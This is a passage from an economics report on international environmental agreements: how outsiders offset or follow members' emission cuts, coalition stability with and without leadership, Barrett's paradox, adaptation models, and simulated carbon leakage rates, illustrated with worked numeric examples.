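The response depends on how similar countries' costs are. Brandt shows that when the correlation between those costs falls below a certain level, a country no longer benefits from acting alone to send the signal. His examples of shared costs are wind power and the switch from coal to gas. If one country shows that it can connect wind turbines to its grid cheaply, other windy countries learn something about their own costs, but a country with hardly any wind learns little.

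Brandt's main historical example is the 1987 negotiation of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. The talks seemed about to collapse until firms in the United States developed affordable substitutes, after which producers stood to gain from a ban. This supports the idea that evidence of low costs can change a government's position. It is weaker evidence for signalling by restraint, because the substitutes themselves were new and the evidence of low costs did not come from a government's costly unilateral cut.

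Domestic politics can strengthen the effect. Industry groups often argue that restraint would be too expensive, and a government without its own figures may believe them. A successful cut abroad makes that argument harder to defend, especially if the two countries have similar industries.

The information outsiders can get from a cut is also limited. In the 2003 paper, Brandt argues that a cut reveals little about the damage from a global pollutant, because one country's emissions barely affect the total. His 2013 model instead treats a cut as a signal that damage is high. In either case, outsiders update their beliefs only once, and then respond to further cuts along their new reaction function, which can still slope down.

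Brandt also warns that the country that acts first is likely to be disappointed. Suppose five governments each estimate how much restraint the others would add if one government cut first. Their estimates are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 units, and acting first is worthwhile only if the others add at least 7. Only the government that expects 8 acts. If the true response is close to the average estimate of 5, that government ends up worse off than if it had not acted. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

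Brandt suggests that governments with strong environmental values are especially prone to this error because they tend to assume that others share those values. A would-be leader's forecast of how many will follow is therefore probably too high. The leader can still be better off if it gains in some other way. Brandt gives the example of Denmark, whose subsidies for wind turbines could pay off through exports if other countries later cut their emissions.

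### Adding the channels up

The usual mistake is to estimate the effect of one channel and treat it as the outsiders' whole response. A study of fuel markets may report 15% leakage and a study of technology may report −30%, and each may be right about its own channel. Adding such figures doesn't give the whole response exactly either, because outsiders that care about the harm also respond to how the other channels change total restraint.

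The free-riding formula from the ten-party example can take account of this. Let *S* be the sum of the outsiders' g/c ratios, as before. Let *f* be the restraint that outsiders would add for each unit of the members' cut because of prices, incomes, technology and information, if the marginal benefit of restraint stayed the same. It is negative if these channels lead them to restrain less. The leakage rate is then

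(S − f) / (1 + S)

With *S* = 0.25, free riding alone causes leakage of 20%. If cheaper fuel and relocation lead outsiders to withdraw 0.15 units, *f* is −0.15 and leakage rises to 32%. If new technology also leads them to add 0.30, *f* becomes 0.15 and leakage falls to 8%. Leakage is negative only if *f* exceeds *S*. The formula is an approximation for small changes, because each adjustment by outsiders also moves the fuel price a little.

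| Channel | Effect on outsiders' output | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced harm (free riding) | Up, if each further unit of restraint is worth less | Does the outsider hold back now because of the harm, and how fast does its marginal benefit fall? |
| Fuel price | Up | Does the outsider have a binding cap? How strongly do its demand and the world's supply respond to the price? |
| Relocation | Up | Can the outsider replace the members' production, and are its plants dirtier? |
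| Consumers' substitution | Down | Does its government adjust policy when goods become more expensive relative to clean air? |
| Income | Down for exporters of energy-heavy goods, up for importers of these goods and for fuel exporters | What does the outsider sell, and do its people demand a cleaner environment as they get richer? |
| Technology | Down, if it makes further restraint cheaper | Does the knowledge reach the outsider, and does marginal cost fall by a larger percentage than marginal benefit? |
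| Information | Down, if the cut reveals low costs | Was the outsider unsure about costs, are its costs similar to the members', and would a high-cost party have made the same cut? |

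## Working out who joins when outsiders offset restraint

Agreements stay small even when outsiders don't react, so leakage isn't the only reason few parties join. Leakage reduces the benefit of members' restraint, but a stable agreement can be either smaller or larger when outsiders react than when they don't, depending on who moves first.

### Three members without any leakage

Suppose each of ten parties gains 1 from every unit of total restraint, however much restraint there already is. A party gives up q²/2 when it restrains by *q* units, so its marginal loss is *q*. An outsider then restrains by 1 unit whatever the others do. Each member of a *p*-member agreement counts the gain to all members and restrains by *p* units.

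If one member leaves, it cuts its own restraint from *p* units to 1. Each of the p − 1 remaining members also restrains by 1 unit less, because the agreement now counts the gains of one party fewer. Total restraint therefore falls by 2(p − 1), and the leaver loses that much in benefits. In return, its costs fall from p²/2 to 1/2. Staying is at least as good as leaving if

2(p − 1) ≥ (p² − 1)/2

Dividing both sides by p − 1 gives 4 ≥ p + 1, so no agreement with more than three members is stable. In an agreement of four, for example, each member gets 14 but would get 15.5 by leaving. In an agreement of three, each member gets 11.5 and would get the same by leaving, so it has no reason to leave. An outsider to the three gets 15.5 and would get only 14 by joining.

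*On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) derives the same limit and notes that it does not depend on how serious the harm is. If each unit of restraint were worth twice as much, everyone would restrain twice as much, and what a member gains and loses by staying would both be four times as large. The third member is always indifferent between staying and leaving, so an agreement of two is also stable, and any extra burden from signing, however small, would make the third member leave. The order of moves makes no difference here, because outsiders do not respond to members' restraint.

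Membership stays small because costs are convex. The cost a member saves by leaving grows with the square of the number of members, while the restraint it loses grows only in proportion to that number. The three-member agreement raises total restraint from 10 units to 16, compared with 100 if all ten parties acted together, and achieves 12% of the possible gain in the parties' combined payoff. An analyst therefore can't infer from an agreement's small size that leakage is the cause.

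### Adding leakage when everyone moves at once

In the ten-party example from the earlier sections, with benefit Q − Q²/2 and cost 2q², outsiders do react. To solve the second stage for an agreement with *p* members, write B' for the marginal benefit, 1 − Q. Each member restrains by pB'/4 and each outsider by B'/4. Adding these up over all ten parties and substituting the total into B' = 1 − Q gives

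B' = 4 / (14 + p² − p)

With two members, B' is 0.25, so each member restrains by 0.125 and each outsider by 0.0625. Compared with no agreement, the two members raise their joint restraint from 0.143 to 0.250, and the other eight cut theirs from 0.571 to 0.500, a leakage rate of 67%. Each member's payoff falls from 0.4490 to 0.4375, so either would gain by leaving, and the agreement collapses.

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. The last two columns are for member leadership, which the next part explains.

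| Number of members | Member's payoff, simultaneous moves | Outsider's payoff, simultaneous moves | Member's payoff, members lead | Outsider's payoff, members lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | 0.4490 | – | 0.4490 |
| 2 | 0.4375 | 0.4609 | 0.4500 | 0.4438 |
| 3 | 0.4350 | 0.4750 | 0.4490 | 0.4509 |
| 4 | 0.4408 | 0.4852 | 0.4512 | 0.4628 |
| 5 | 0.4498 | 0.4913 | 0.4558 | 0.4753 |
| 10 | 0.4808 | – | 0.4808 | – |

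With simultaneous moves, a member would gain by leaving an agreement of any size if the others stayed. Even in an agreement of all ten, a member gets 0.4808 but would get 0.4986 as the only outsider.

Members can also lose when their agreement grows. If a third party joins the first two, the three raise their combined restraint from 0.3125 to 0.45, and the seven remaining outsiders cut theirs from 0.4375 to 0.35. Each original member's payoff drops from 0.4375 to 0.4350, and the newcomer's drops from 0.4609 to 0.4350. They lose because the members maximise their joint payoff taking the outsiders' restraint as given, and the outsiders then restrain less. This offsetting weakens as membership grows, because fewer outsiders remain. From the fourth member onwards, each new member makes the existing ones better off.

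An outsider's payoff rises every time the agreement grows, from 0.4490 with no agreement to 0.4913 with five members. Economists call this a *positive externality*. It makes a large agreement hard to hold together, because the more the members achieve, the better it is to be outside. Finus therefore separates profitability, where each member does better than with no agreement, from the condition that no member wants to leave. The five-member agreement in the table is just profitable, since each member gets 0.4498 rather than 0.4490, but a member that left would get 0.4852.

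An agreement of two can survive if leakage is weaker than in the example, where it is strong. The example sets the cost parameter *c* at 4. For other values, two members stay together if c² − 12c − 256 is at least zero, which means *c* must be about 23 or more. The eight outsiders then offset no more than about 26% of the two members' cut. If *c* is 36, for instance, they offset 18%, and each member gets 0.1875, compared with 0.1853 without an agreement.

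A third member never stays, because it was indifferent without leakage and any leakage makes leaving the better choice. Finus and colleagues report the general result that, with quadratic benefits and costs, downward-sloping reaction functions and simultaneous moves, the stable size is one or two, where one means no agreement. The first coalition models, by Carraro and Siniscalco and by Hoel in the early 1990s, gave similarly pessimistic results.

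Eichner and Pethig (2012), in *Stable climate coalitions (Nash) and international trade*, add world markets for fuel and consumer goods to the simultaneous game and again find that a stable agreement has at most two members. If membership is held fixed, opening trade leads members to tighten their emission caps and outsiders to loosen theirs, and world emissions rise. A two-member agreement that was stable without trade may then become unstable, and trade never creates a stable agreement where there was none.

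### When members move first

With four members, the six outsiders offset 60% of any extra restraint. If the members move first, they take this into account and stop adding restraint when the marginal cost reaches 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 times one party's marginal benefit, instead of four times.

Each of the four members therefore restrains by 0.098 instead of 0.154, which shifts some of the restraint to the outsiders, who each restrain by 0.061 instead of 0.038. Total restraint is 0.756, compared with 0.846 when the same four members and the outsiders move simultaneously. Each member's payoff is higher (0.4512 instead of 0.4408), and each outsider's is lower (0.4628 instead of 0.4852).

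Both changes make membership more attractive. In the table, a member of the leading agreement of four gets 0.4512 and would get 0.4509 by leaving, so it stays. An outsider's payoff would fall from 0.4628 to 0.4558 if it joined, so it stays out. Four is the only stable size, but a member gains only 0.0003 by staying. If membership cost each party 0.001 in administrative expenses, the fourth member would leave and the agreement would settle at three.

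Finus and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Whenever reaction functions slope down, leadership makes the members of an agreement of any given size better off and the outsiders worse off, as long as there are some of each. This makes staying in more rewarding and leaving less rewarding, so the stable size is at least as large as with simultaneous moves. The stable size is also at least two, because two parties can't lose by leading. They could always restrain as much as they did before the agreement, and the outsiders would then have no reason to change. With quadratic payoffs, the stable size ranges from two to all parties, although the evidence for the upper part of this range comes from simulations.

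A small agreement with leadership can even reduce total restraint. In the ten-party example, two leaders face 67% leakage, so they restrain only until marginal cost reaches two thirds of one party's marginal benefit. Compared with no agreement, each leader cuts its restraint from 0.071 to 0.050, the outsiders make up only part of the difference, and total restraint falls from 0.714 to 0.700. The outsiders' payoff drops to 0.4438, so the agreement's externality on them turns from positive to negative, and an outsider has a strong reason to join. This is part of why the agreement grows to four members.

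### Would outsiders believe the leaders?

Leadership works only if the members can commit to little restraint. Once the six outsiders have settled on 0.061 each, the four members would like to raise their own restraint from 0.098 to 0.127, because that would increase their payoff from 0.4512 to 0.4598. Outsiders that expect this have no reason to restrain by as much as 0.061. They wait, the outcome is the same as under simultaneous moves, and the agreement is no longer stable.

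In this model, a group that promises a level of restraint is later tempted to exceed it. People usually worry that the group will fall short, and each member does have that temptation individually. To lead, the members need something that stops them from doing more later, such as power plants that would be expensive to close early. A public pledge of a minimum level of restraint does not help, because the members remain free to exceed it.

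It is also unclear why the members should lead. In the ten-party example, a single party that could commit first would promise to restrain by only 0.023 and get 0.4538, which is more than it would get as one of four leading members. Finus and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a party can't lead alone. But a large outsider that can build capacity quickly and visibly may be better able to commit than a group of governments that have to agree on every change. If outsiders move first, they push the burden onto the members instead.

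Before using results based on leadership, an analyst should therefore find out what binds the members, whether outsiders can observe it, and whether any outsider could bind itself sooner. If the answers are doubtful, the simultaneous version is the safer choice when reaction functions slope down. It predicts fewer members but more restraint from any given membership.

### Barrett's paradox

In the example, full cooperation would raise the ten parties' combined payoff by only 7% over no agreement. The four-member agreement achieves 29% of that gain, raising the payoff by about 2%.

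Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded from both a single-round model and a repeated one that self-enforcing agreements can do little when many countries share the resource. This is known as the *paradox of cooperation*: a stable agreement is either small, or large when there is little to gain from cooperating. The table shows both cases for ten parties when members lead and only the cost parameter *c* changes.

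| Cost parameter *c* | Leakage from a single outsider | Gain from full cooperation | Stable size when members lead | Gain from the stable agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3% | 98% | 2 | 7.6% |
| 4 | 20% | 7% | 4 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.7% | 6 | 0.1% |

The parameter *c* affects both how much the parties can gain by cooperating and how many join. When *c* is low, marginal costs rise slowly, and parties acting alone already restrain so much that little remains to be gained. With *c* at 1, total restraint without an agreement is 0.91, and full cooperation would raise it only to 0.99. A low *c* also makes leakage strong, which attracts members by giving leaders a large advantage over outsiders. When *c* is high, the parties restrain little on their own and could gain a great deal by cooperating, but leakage is too weak for leadership to attract additional members.

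With *c* at 36, leadership lowers the agreement's share of the possible gain from 12% to 8%. A two-member agreement is stable under either order of moves, but its members restrain less when they lead.

An agreement is better judged by how much the parties could gain in total from full cooperation, and how much of that gain it secures, than by how many parties have joined. Counting members is a common mistake, and it misleads here because membership rises down the table while the achievement falls. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2022), in *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately*, describe the same pattern in the leadership literature, where agreements grow but welfare hardly improves.

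The members gain little as well. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solve the leadership game and find that members' welfare is near its lowest when the agreement is stable. In the ten-party example, leading members get between 0.4490 and 0.4808 depending on the size of the agreement, and the stable agreement of four gives them 0.4512.

### How large can a leading agreement be?

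Published results disagree about how large a stable agreement can be when its members choose their emissions first. Barrett's simulations produced stable agreements of any size from two countries to all of them, whereas Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis find two, three or four members whenever there are more than four countries. Eichner and Pethig explain the difference by noting that the large stable agreements require countries to cut their emissions to zero or below, as Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis and, separately, Rubio and Ulph (2006) showed. A country that can't remove existing pollution can't cut its emissions below zero.

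The ten-party example shows how to check for this. Suppose marginal harm reaches zero only when emissions do. The marginal benefit of restraint is zero at Q = 1, so the ten parties must emit 1 unit in total, or 0.1 each, when none restrains. With *c* at 1, each member of the stable agreement of six cuts 98% of its emissions, and each member of an agreement of seven would want to cut 108%. Models that require every country to keep emitting something, whatever the size of the agreement, rule out such a low *c*, and the largest stable agreement they find has four members.

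The case with *c* at 4 also needs this check. The four leading members each cut 98% of their emissions, which is possible, but five members would each want to cut 110%. If cuts can't exceed 100%, a fifth member would get 0.4553 by joining and 0.4628 by staying outside, so the coalition of four remains stable.

Other models allow larger agreements. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* finds that agreements can have significantly more members when countries trade fuel and members act before outsiders, even if every country's emissions stay positive. It adds that this would be good news if larger agreements also cut total emissions by more.

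### When one departure leads to others

The standard stability test assumes that after one member leaves, the rest carry on with a somewhat weaker agreement. This may make leaving look too attractive. If members expect one departure to cause others, larger agreements can hold.

In the linear example, three members would stay together but four wouldn't. A party that leaves an agreement of five should therefore expect another to follow, leaving three members. It would then get 15.5 as an outsider, compared with 17.5 if it had stayed, so an agreement of five is stable. An agreement of six isn't, because if one party left, the other five would stay together. Harstad reports the sequence of stable sizes as 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20, and credits the calculation to Ray and Vohra. The calculation assumes that parties can leave but can't join or return later.

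In the ten-party example with simultaneous moves, the same reasoning gives exactly one stable size, five. If a member leaves, the other four get less than they would with no agreement, so the agreement collapses and the leaver gets 0.4490, only slightly less than the 0.4498 it would get by staying. Leakage supports the agreement here by making every smaller one unprofitable. The agreement of five achieves 68% of the possible gain, more than twice as much as the leading agreement of four.

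In a model of five world regions, Carraro and Botteon (1998), in *Environmental Coalitions with Heterogeneous Countries*, also find that leakage shrinks the equilibrium agreement by offsetting the members' effort, but can stabilise large agreements by making them more profitable. The outcome depends on the size of the leakage and on how the members share the gains.

Harstad describes another way the remaining members' reaction can discourage a country from leaving. In the model, countries negotiate emission caps, but each chooses its own investment in clean energy. If one country leaves, the others may sign only a short agreement, hoping that it will return for the next one. Members then invest less as new talks approach, because a country that has already invested can expect a tighter cap. The country that left also suffers from the resulting emissions, so it loses more by leaving than in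 the standard game, and an agreement with many members can be stable. The threat of a short agreement is credible only if bringing the country back is worth more to the others than the investment they lose. In a very large agreement, one extra member may matter too little, and the others would sign a long agreement without it.

The remaining members' reaction to a departure can matter as much as the outsiders' leakage rate. To predict who will stay, an analyst needs to know whether the remaining members would keep, weaken or abandon the agreement, and what a member considering leaving expects them to do.

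## Working out who joins when outsiders follow restraint

When outsiders follow the members' restraint, a party that leaves an agreement can expect everyone else to show less restraint too. It therefore loses more by leaving, and larger agreements become possible. Trade, technology and information can all make choices strategic complements. So can countries' ability to protect themselves from the harm, and economists have worked out the effect on membership most fully for that case.

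### How self-protection changes the response

Bayramoglu and colleagues add measures such as dykes and air conditioning to the usual game. Climate economists call these measures *adaptation*. Restraint benefits every country, whereas a dyke benefits only the country that builds it. Each country now chooses its restraint *q* and its level of protection *a*, and maximises

B(Q, a) − C(q) − D(a)

Here D is the cost of protection, and the benefit B depends on both total restraint and the country's own protection.

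Protection seems bound to weaken an agreement, because a country behind good dykes has less reason to cut emissions. It does lower restraint in this model, but it also changes how a country responds when others restrain more. Finus and colleagues split that response into two effects:

- The direct effect is the one in Hoel's model, where a country restrains less when others restrain more.
- The indirect effect works through protection. With less flooding to expect, the country builds fewer dykes. It is then more exposed, so each further unit of restraint is worth more to it.

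The sum of the two is written Ψ (psi). With quadratic benefits and costs,

Ψ = f²/d − g

As before, *g* is how fast the marginal benefit of restraint falls when protection stays the same. The new parameter *f* is how much one more unit of protection lowers the value of a unit of restraint, and *d* is how fast the marginal cost of protection rises. When total restraint rises by one unit, the country cuts its protection by *f*/*d* units, and each unit cut raises the value of a unit of restraint by *f*.

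Suppose one more unit of total restraint directly lowers the value of the next unit by $2, but also leads the country to build one kilometre less of dyke, which raises that value by $3. Ψ is then +1, and the country restrains more. If the marginal cost of dykes rose three times as fast, the country would build only a third of a kilometre less, which would raise the value by only $1. Ψ would then be −1, and the country would restrain less.

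The earlier slope formulas still hold with −Ψ in place of *g*. A single outsider's reaction function has slope Ψ/(c − Ψ), and that of *k* identical outsiders has slope kΨ/(c − kΨ). Both slope upward when Ψ is positive.

The literature uses "substitutes" and "complements" to describe both how different countries' restraint levels are related, which is the meaning in this report, and how restraint and protection are related within one country. Dykes and emission cuts usually replace each other, so they are substitutes in the second sense. Because *f* is squared, they can still make different countries' restraint levels complements in the first sense. To avoid confusion, the rest of this section says that restraint and protection *replace* or *reinforce* each other.

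### Assumptions that decide the sign

Breton and Sbragia (2025), in *Adaptation and mitigation strategies against climate change*, survey these models using a measure of vulnerability that equals −Ψ. Their comparison shows that the slope of the reaction functions depends on the damage function the modeller picks. In several models, damage depends on pollution minus protection, so a unit of protection has the same effect on a country as a unit less of pollution. Reaction functions then always slope down. If damage instead rises in proportion to pollution, and protection lowers the damage per unit of pollution, they slope up.

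Choosing a standard damage function may therefore fix the sign of the response before the analyst looks at any evidence. Breton and Sbragia suspect that upward slopes are uncommon in practice. Such slopes require that damage accelerates little as pollution grows and that protection strongly affects how much harm each unit of pollution does.

Outsiders may respond in different directions. Breton and Sbragia describe a two-country model by Eisenack and Kähler in which one country's reaction function slopes downward and the other's slopes upward. If the countries can choose who commits first, the country with the downward-sloping function leads and the other follows. Emissions fall and both countries are better off than if they had moved simultaneously. Members of an agreement can thus gain from leading even if only some outsiders follow, provided those outsiders have a large enough effect on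 total emissions.

The results below also assume that countries choose protection together with restraint or after it. A country that builds its dykes first can commit itself to little restraint later, which leaves more of the restraint to others. In the models that Breton and Sbragia survey, this makes the world as a whole worse off. *An Adaptation-Mitigation Game* (Borrero and Rubio, 2021) uses this order of moves to compare an agreement on both protection and emissions with an agreement on protection alone.

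### A ceiling on the response

In the previous section's linear example, ten parties each bore a cost of q²/2, and every unit of total restraint was worth 1 to each of them. To extend the example to complements, suppose that once each party has chosen its best level of protection, the value of a unit starts at 1 and rises by Ψ with each unit of total restraint. The cost curvature *c* is 1, so Ψ/c equals Ψ.

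The model has a solution only if Ψ is small enough relative to *c*. Suppose all ten parties belong to the agreement and each restrains by one more unit. Total restraint rises by 10, so the next unit is worth 10Ψ more to each party and 100Ψ more to all of them together. The marginal cost of each party's restraint rises by *c*. If 100Ψ exceeds *c*, every increase makes the next one more attractive, and the parties never want to stop. Ψ/c therefore has to stay below 0.01, or below 1/n² with *n* parties.

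This ceiling keeps negative leakage small. With ten parties, a single outsider adds at most about 0.01 units for each unit that the others add. Even when nine outsiders respond to one party, they add less than 0.1 units in total, so the leakage rate can't fall below −10%. With 100 parties, the limit is −1%. Complements in this model therefore do little to amplify a given cut, and affect the outcome mainly by changing who joins.

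### Three members or everyone

Finus and colleagues solve the game for seven or more identical countries and find that an agreement of three is always stable. An agreement of all countries is also stable if Ψ passes a threshold, but no other size is. When both sizes are stable, every country does better in the full agreement.

To check the threshold for ten parties, work out the second stage for *p* members. If B' is the marginal benefit to one party, each member restrains by pB' and each outsider by B', which gives

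B' = 1 / (1 − Ψ(p² − p + 10))

The next step is to compare a party's payoff in the full agreement with its payoff as the only outsider to an agreement of nine. The table does this for several values of Ψ/c, with member leadership in the last column.

| Ψ/c | Payoff in the full agreement | Payoff after leaving, simultaneous moves | Payoff after leaving, members lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
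| 0.005 | 100 | 186 | 188 |
| 0.009 | 500 | 746 | 789 |
| 0.00954 | 1,087 | 1,043 | 1,122 |
| 0.0096 | 1,250 | 1,087 | 1,172 |

With simultaneous moves, staying becomes the better choice once Ψ/c reaches 7/736, or about 0.0095. The ceiling is 0.01, so full membership is stable only in the top 5% of the permitted range. For *n* parties, the stability condition of Finus and colleagues reduces to

Ψ/c ≥ (n − 3) / (n³ − 3n² + 4n − 4)

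The stable band covers the top 11% of the range with seven parties, but only the top 0.04% with 100. Showing that outsiders would follow is therefore far from enough to predict that everyone will join. For example, at a Ψ/c of 0.005, restraint levels are complements, but the full agreement still collapses because a party that leaves gets 186 instead of 100.

In the linear case, the third member of a three-member agreement is indifferent between staying and leaving, and any upward slope gives it a reason to stay. When Ψ/c is 0.0096, each of the three members gets 14.3 and would get 13.8 by leaving. An outsider gets 19.9 and would get 18.8 as the fourth member, so it stays out.

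An agreement of three can't grow into the full agreement one party at a time, even though everyone would be much better off in the full agreement. In every agreement of four to nine members, at least one member would gain by leaving. A member of an agreement of nine, for example, gets 204 and would get 332 by leaving. The seven outsiders would have to join at the same time, each confident that the other six were doing the same. Finding that the full agreement is stable shows that it would hold once formed, but doesn't explain how it would form.

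### Why leaving the full agreement costs so much

In the linear example where outsiders do not respond, one departure from the full agreement lowers total restraint from 100 units to 82. When Ψ/c is 0.0096, one departure lowers the total from 2,500 units to 385.

The party that leaves cuts its own restraint from 250 units to about 5. The other nine no longer count its gains in their decisions, so they restrain less too. Less total restraint makes each unit worth less to everyone, so they cut back again. In the end, the value of a unit to one party has dropped from 25 to 4.7, and each remaining member restrains by 42 units instead of 250.

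By leaving, the party would save 31,239 in costs but lose 31,402 in benefits, so it narrowly prefers to stay. In the linear case, it would lose far less in benefits than it would save. The difference between the two cases comes almost entirely from how the remaining members respond. A single outsider adds only 0.01 units for each unit the members add, but nine members withdraw 3.5 units for each unit the outsider withdraws, because each member takes account of the effect on all nine.

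A steeper response can also undermine the agreement once restraint reaches a physical limit. Finus and colleagues consider only cases in which every party stops short of the limit. Suppose that Ψ/c is 0.02, above the ceiling, and that no party can restrain by more than 10 units. In the full agreement, all ten parties restrain by 10 units and each gets 150. If one leaves, the other nine still want to restrain by 10 units each, and the party that left gets 175. It leaves because the others no longer reduce their restraint in response.

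### When members move first

Under strategic substitutes, members that move first restrain less than they would under simultaneous moves and shift some of the burden onto outsiders. Under strategic complements, they restrain more, because they know outsiders will respond by restraining a little more too. Finus and colleagues prove that, under complements, everyone restrains more and gets a higher payoff than under simultaneous moves, with outsiders gaining more than members.

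Suppose nine members face one outsider and Ψ/c is 0.0096. If the members lead, total restraint rises from 385 units to 403. Each member's payoff rises by only 0.4, because the cost of its extra restraint offsets most of its extra benefit, while the outsider's payoff rises by 85.

This is why leadership makes the full agreement harder to sustain. A party in the full agreement gets the same payoff under either order of moves, since there are no outsiders to lead. But a party that leaves does better if the nine others then act as leaders than if everyone moves at once. Leadership therefore raises the threshold for full membership from 0.00951 to 0.00956. Between these values, as in the table's row for 0.00954, the full agreement is stable only if moves are simultaneous.

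Whether members need to commit to a binding minimum also depends on which way the outsiders' reaction function slopes, so an analyst should know the slope before recommending one. Under substitutes, leading members are tempted to restrain more once outsiders have responded, so promising a minimum doesn't help them. Under complements, they have restrained more than they would like and are tempted to restrain less once outsiders have followed, so they need a binding minimum.

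### Large agreements that achieve little

Bayramoglu and colleagues welcomed the possibility of large agreements, which they associated with more restraint and higher welfare worldwide. Finus and colleagues accept that such agreements can be stable, but measure what they achieve using two indices, both in percent of the countries' combined payoff without an agreement. The *possible gain* is the increase in that payoff from no agreement to full cooperation, and the *achieved gain* is the increase from no agreement to the stable agreement.

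The next table gives the largest stable size in three of their simulations with 100 countries. The achieved gains are for simultaneous moves.

| Simulation | Stable size, simultaneous / members lead | Possible gain if restraint and protection replace each other | Achieved gain | Possible gain if they reinforce each other | Achieved gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 3 / 3 | 176% | 0.21% | 618% | 0.73% |
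| Case 1 | 100 / 3 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.23 million % | 1.23 million % |
| Case 2 | 100 / 100 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.26 billion % | 1.26 billion % |

If restraint and protection are substitutes, Barrett's paradox still holds. In the base case, only three countries join, although cooperation could achieve a great deal. All 100 join in the other two cases, but their cooperation changes almost nothing.

A large membership is no more a sign of success here than under substitutes. In these simulations, an agreement of three raises the combined payoff by 0.21%, about twenty times as much as an agreement of all 100 does in Case 1. An agreement's share of the possible gain can also mislead, because the share is 100% even when the possible gain is negligible, as long as the agreement secures all of it. It helps to report the gain in absolute terms too, because percentage increases in payoff depend on what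 else the payoff includes. Adding a fixed income to every country's payoff would shrink them without changing anyone's decision.

### Why the possible gain is so small

The cause is easier to see with ten parties and a full payoff function. Suppose each party gets

10.3Q − 0.02Q² + a(10 − Q) − 50q² − a²/2

In this payoff, *f* and *d* are 1, *g* is 0.04 and *c* is 100, so Ψ/c is 0.0096 and the full agreement is stable. Without an agreement, each party relies on almost 10 units of protection and gets 50.01. In the full agreement, total restraint rises from 0.03 units to 7.5, protection falls to 2.5 units, and each party gets 51.13, a gain of 2.2%.

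The first unit of total restraint is worth only 0.3 to a party here, because protection already deals with most of the harm. A higher value wouldn't fit the rest of the example. The reaction function slopes upward only while countries still have protection to give up when others restrain more, and near the ceiling restraint grows so fast that they would soon have no protection left. If the first unit were worth 0.5, the formulas would give total restraint of 12.5 units and a negative amount of protection.

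If the full agreement is stable, the possible gain with ten parties and this kind of payoff is at most about 5%. With 100 parties, the limit is about 0.04%, which fits the figures Finus and colleagues report.

If restraint instead makes protection more useful, the term a(10 − Q) becomes a(10 + Q). Ψ and the stable sizes stay the same, but the first unit of restraint is now worth 20.3, and protection rises with restraint, so it never falls to zero. Each party gets 95 without an agreement and about 5,200 in the full agreement. This is the only exception to the paradox in the simulations, and the gains are so large because restraint and protection each make the other more valuable without limit.

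Finus and colleagues doubt that the exception is realistic. In an extensive search, they found only one study that claims such a relationship, on flood prevention along the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers. In theory, it could arise if lower emissions make protection cheaper to build, but they expect this to hold only when emissions are very high. Most empirical work on adaptation doesn't estimate how it interacts with restraint, so there is little evidence either way. The relationship needs to be checked separately for problems other than climate. Bayramoglu and colleagues suggest, for instance, that public spending on infrastructure can raise the value of houses and so make private flood protection more worthwhile.

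### Agreements of intermediate size

The prediction that either three parties or all of them join also depends on the payoff function. Heugues (2009), in *International Environmental Cooperation*, models countries whose emissions are complements. When the complementarity is weak, the only stable agreement can include half of the countries, without side payments or links to other issues. The full agreement never forms. With ten parties, an agreement of half would have five members, whereas Finus and colleagues predict three or ten.

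In both models, parties have less incentive to stay outside when outsiders respond to restraint with restraint of their own, but neither model makes full membership likely. The models differ in how many parties join, so the direction of the outsiders' response isn't enough to forecast the size of an agreement. A forecast also requires knowing the payoffs, especially how a party's gain from restraint changes as more parties take part.

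## Estimating leakage from models and data

The ten-party examples assumed values for *g* and *c*. For real agreements, economists have estimated outsiders' response in three ways. Some simulate the world economy with and without the members' policy. Some compare trade and emissions before and after a policy took effect. Others test whether governments tighten their rules when other governments do. Each method holds something different fixed, so their estimates aren't interchangeable.

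### How a simulated economy produces a leakage rate

Most simulated leakage rates come from computable general equilibrium models, which represent the world economy as markets whose prices adjust until supply equals demand in each. *The Strategic Value of Carbon Tariffs* (Böhringer, Carbone and Rutherford, 2013) uses a typical one, with nine regions and 13 sectors. Firms choose the cheapest mix of labour, capital, energy and materials, and one representative household per region spends the region's income.

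The modellers first set the parameters so that the model reproduces real production, trade and emissions in 2007. They take the elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and producers respond to prices, from other studies. Then they add a carbon tax in the member countries and solve for the new prices. They calculate the leakage rate by comparing emissions with and without the tax.

In 2007, the members emitted 12.32 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and the outsiders 13.92 billion. In the simulation, the members' emissions fall by 22.01%, or 2.71 billion tonnes, and the outsiders' rise by 1.78%, or 0.25 billion. The leakage rate is 0.25/2.71, or about 9%.

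Dividing the two percentages instead gives 8%, which is nearly right only because the two groups emit similar amounts. Suppose the members emit 10 of the world's 100 units and cut them by 20%, and outsiders' emissions rise by 0.4%. Dividing the percentages gives leakage of 2%, but the members have cut 2 units and the outsiders have added 0.36, so leakage is actually 18%.

In this calculation, the outsiders' governments do nothing, and emissions in their countries rise because firms and households respond to prices. The model also includes no value for climate damage, and capital cannot move between regions, so the 9% estimate leaves out free riding and investment that moves abroad.

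Two elasticities matter most. The first measures how readily buyers replace one country's steel with another's, and the second measures how strongly fuel producers cut supply when the price falls. Leakage tends to be higher when buyers switch easily or producers cut supply only slightly.

### Why simulated rates differ

Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford (2012), in *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy*, report an Energy Modeling Forum comparison that gave several models the same data and the same policy, in which industrialised countries alone had to cut world emissions by 10%. Leakage ranged from 5% to 19%, with a mean of 12%. Since the models shared their data and policy, this spread comes mainly from how the modellers built them.

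The forum then added border carbon adjustment, which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making the goods they import and refunds exporters' carbon costs. Mean leakage fell to 8%, with a range of 2% to 12%. The worldwide cost of the cut hardly changed, but outsiders bore more of it. Members had lost three times as much income as outsiders before the adjustment was added, but the two groups lost about the same afterward.

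Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, obtained the 130% that Harstad cites. His estimates start at 25%, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), which attributes the gap to three assumptions:

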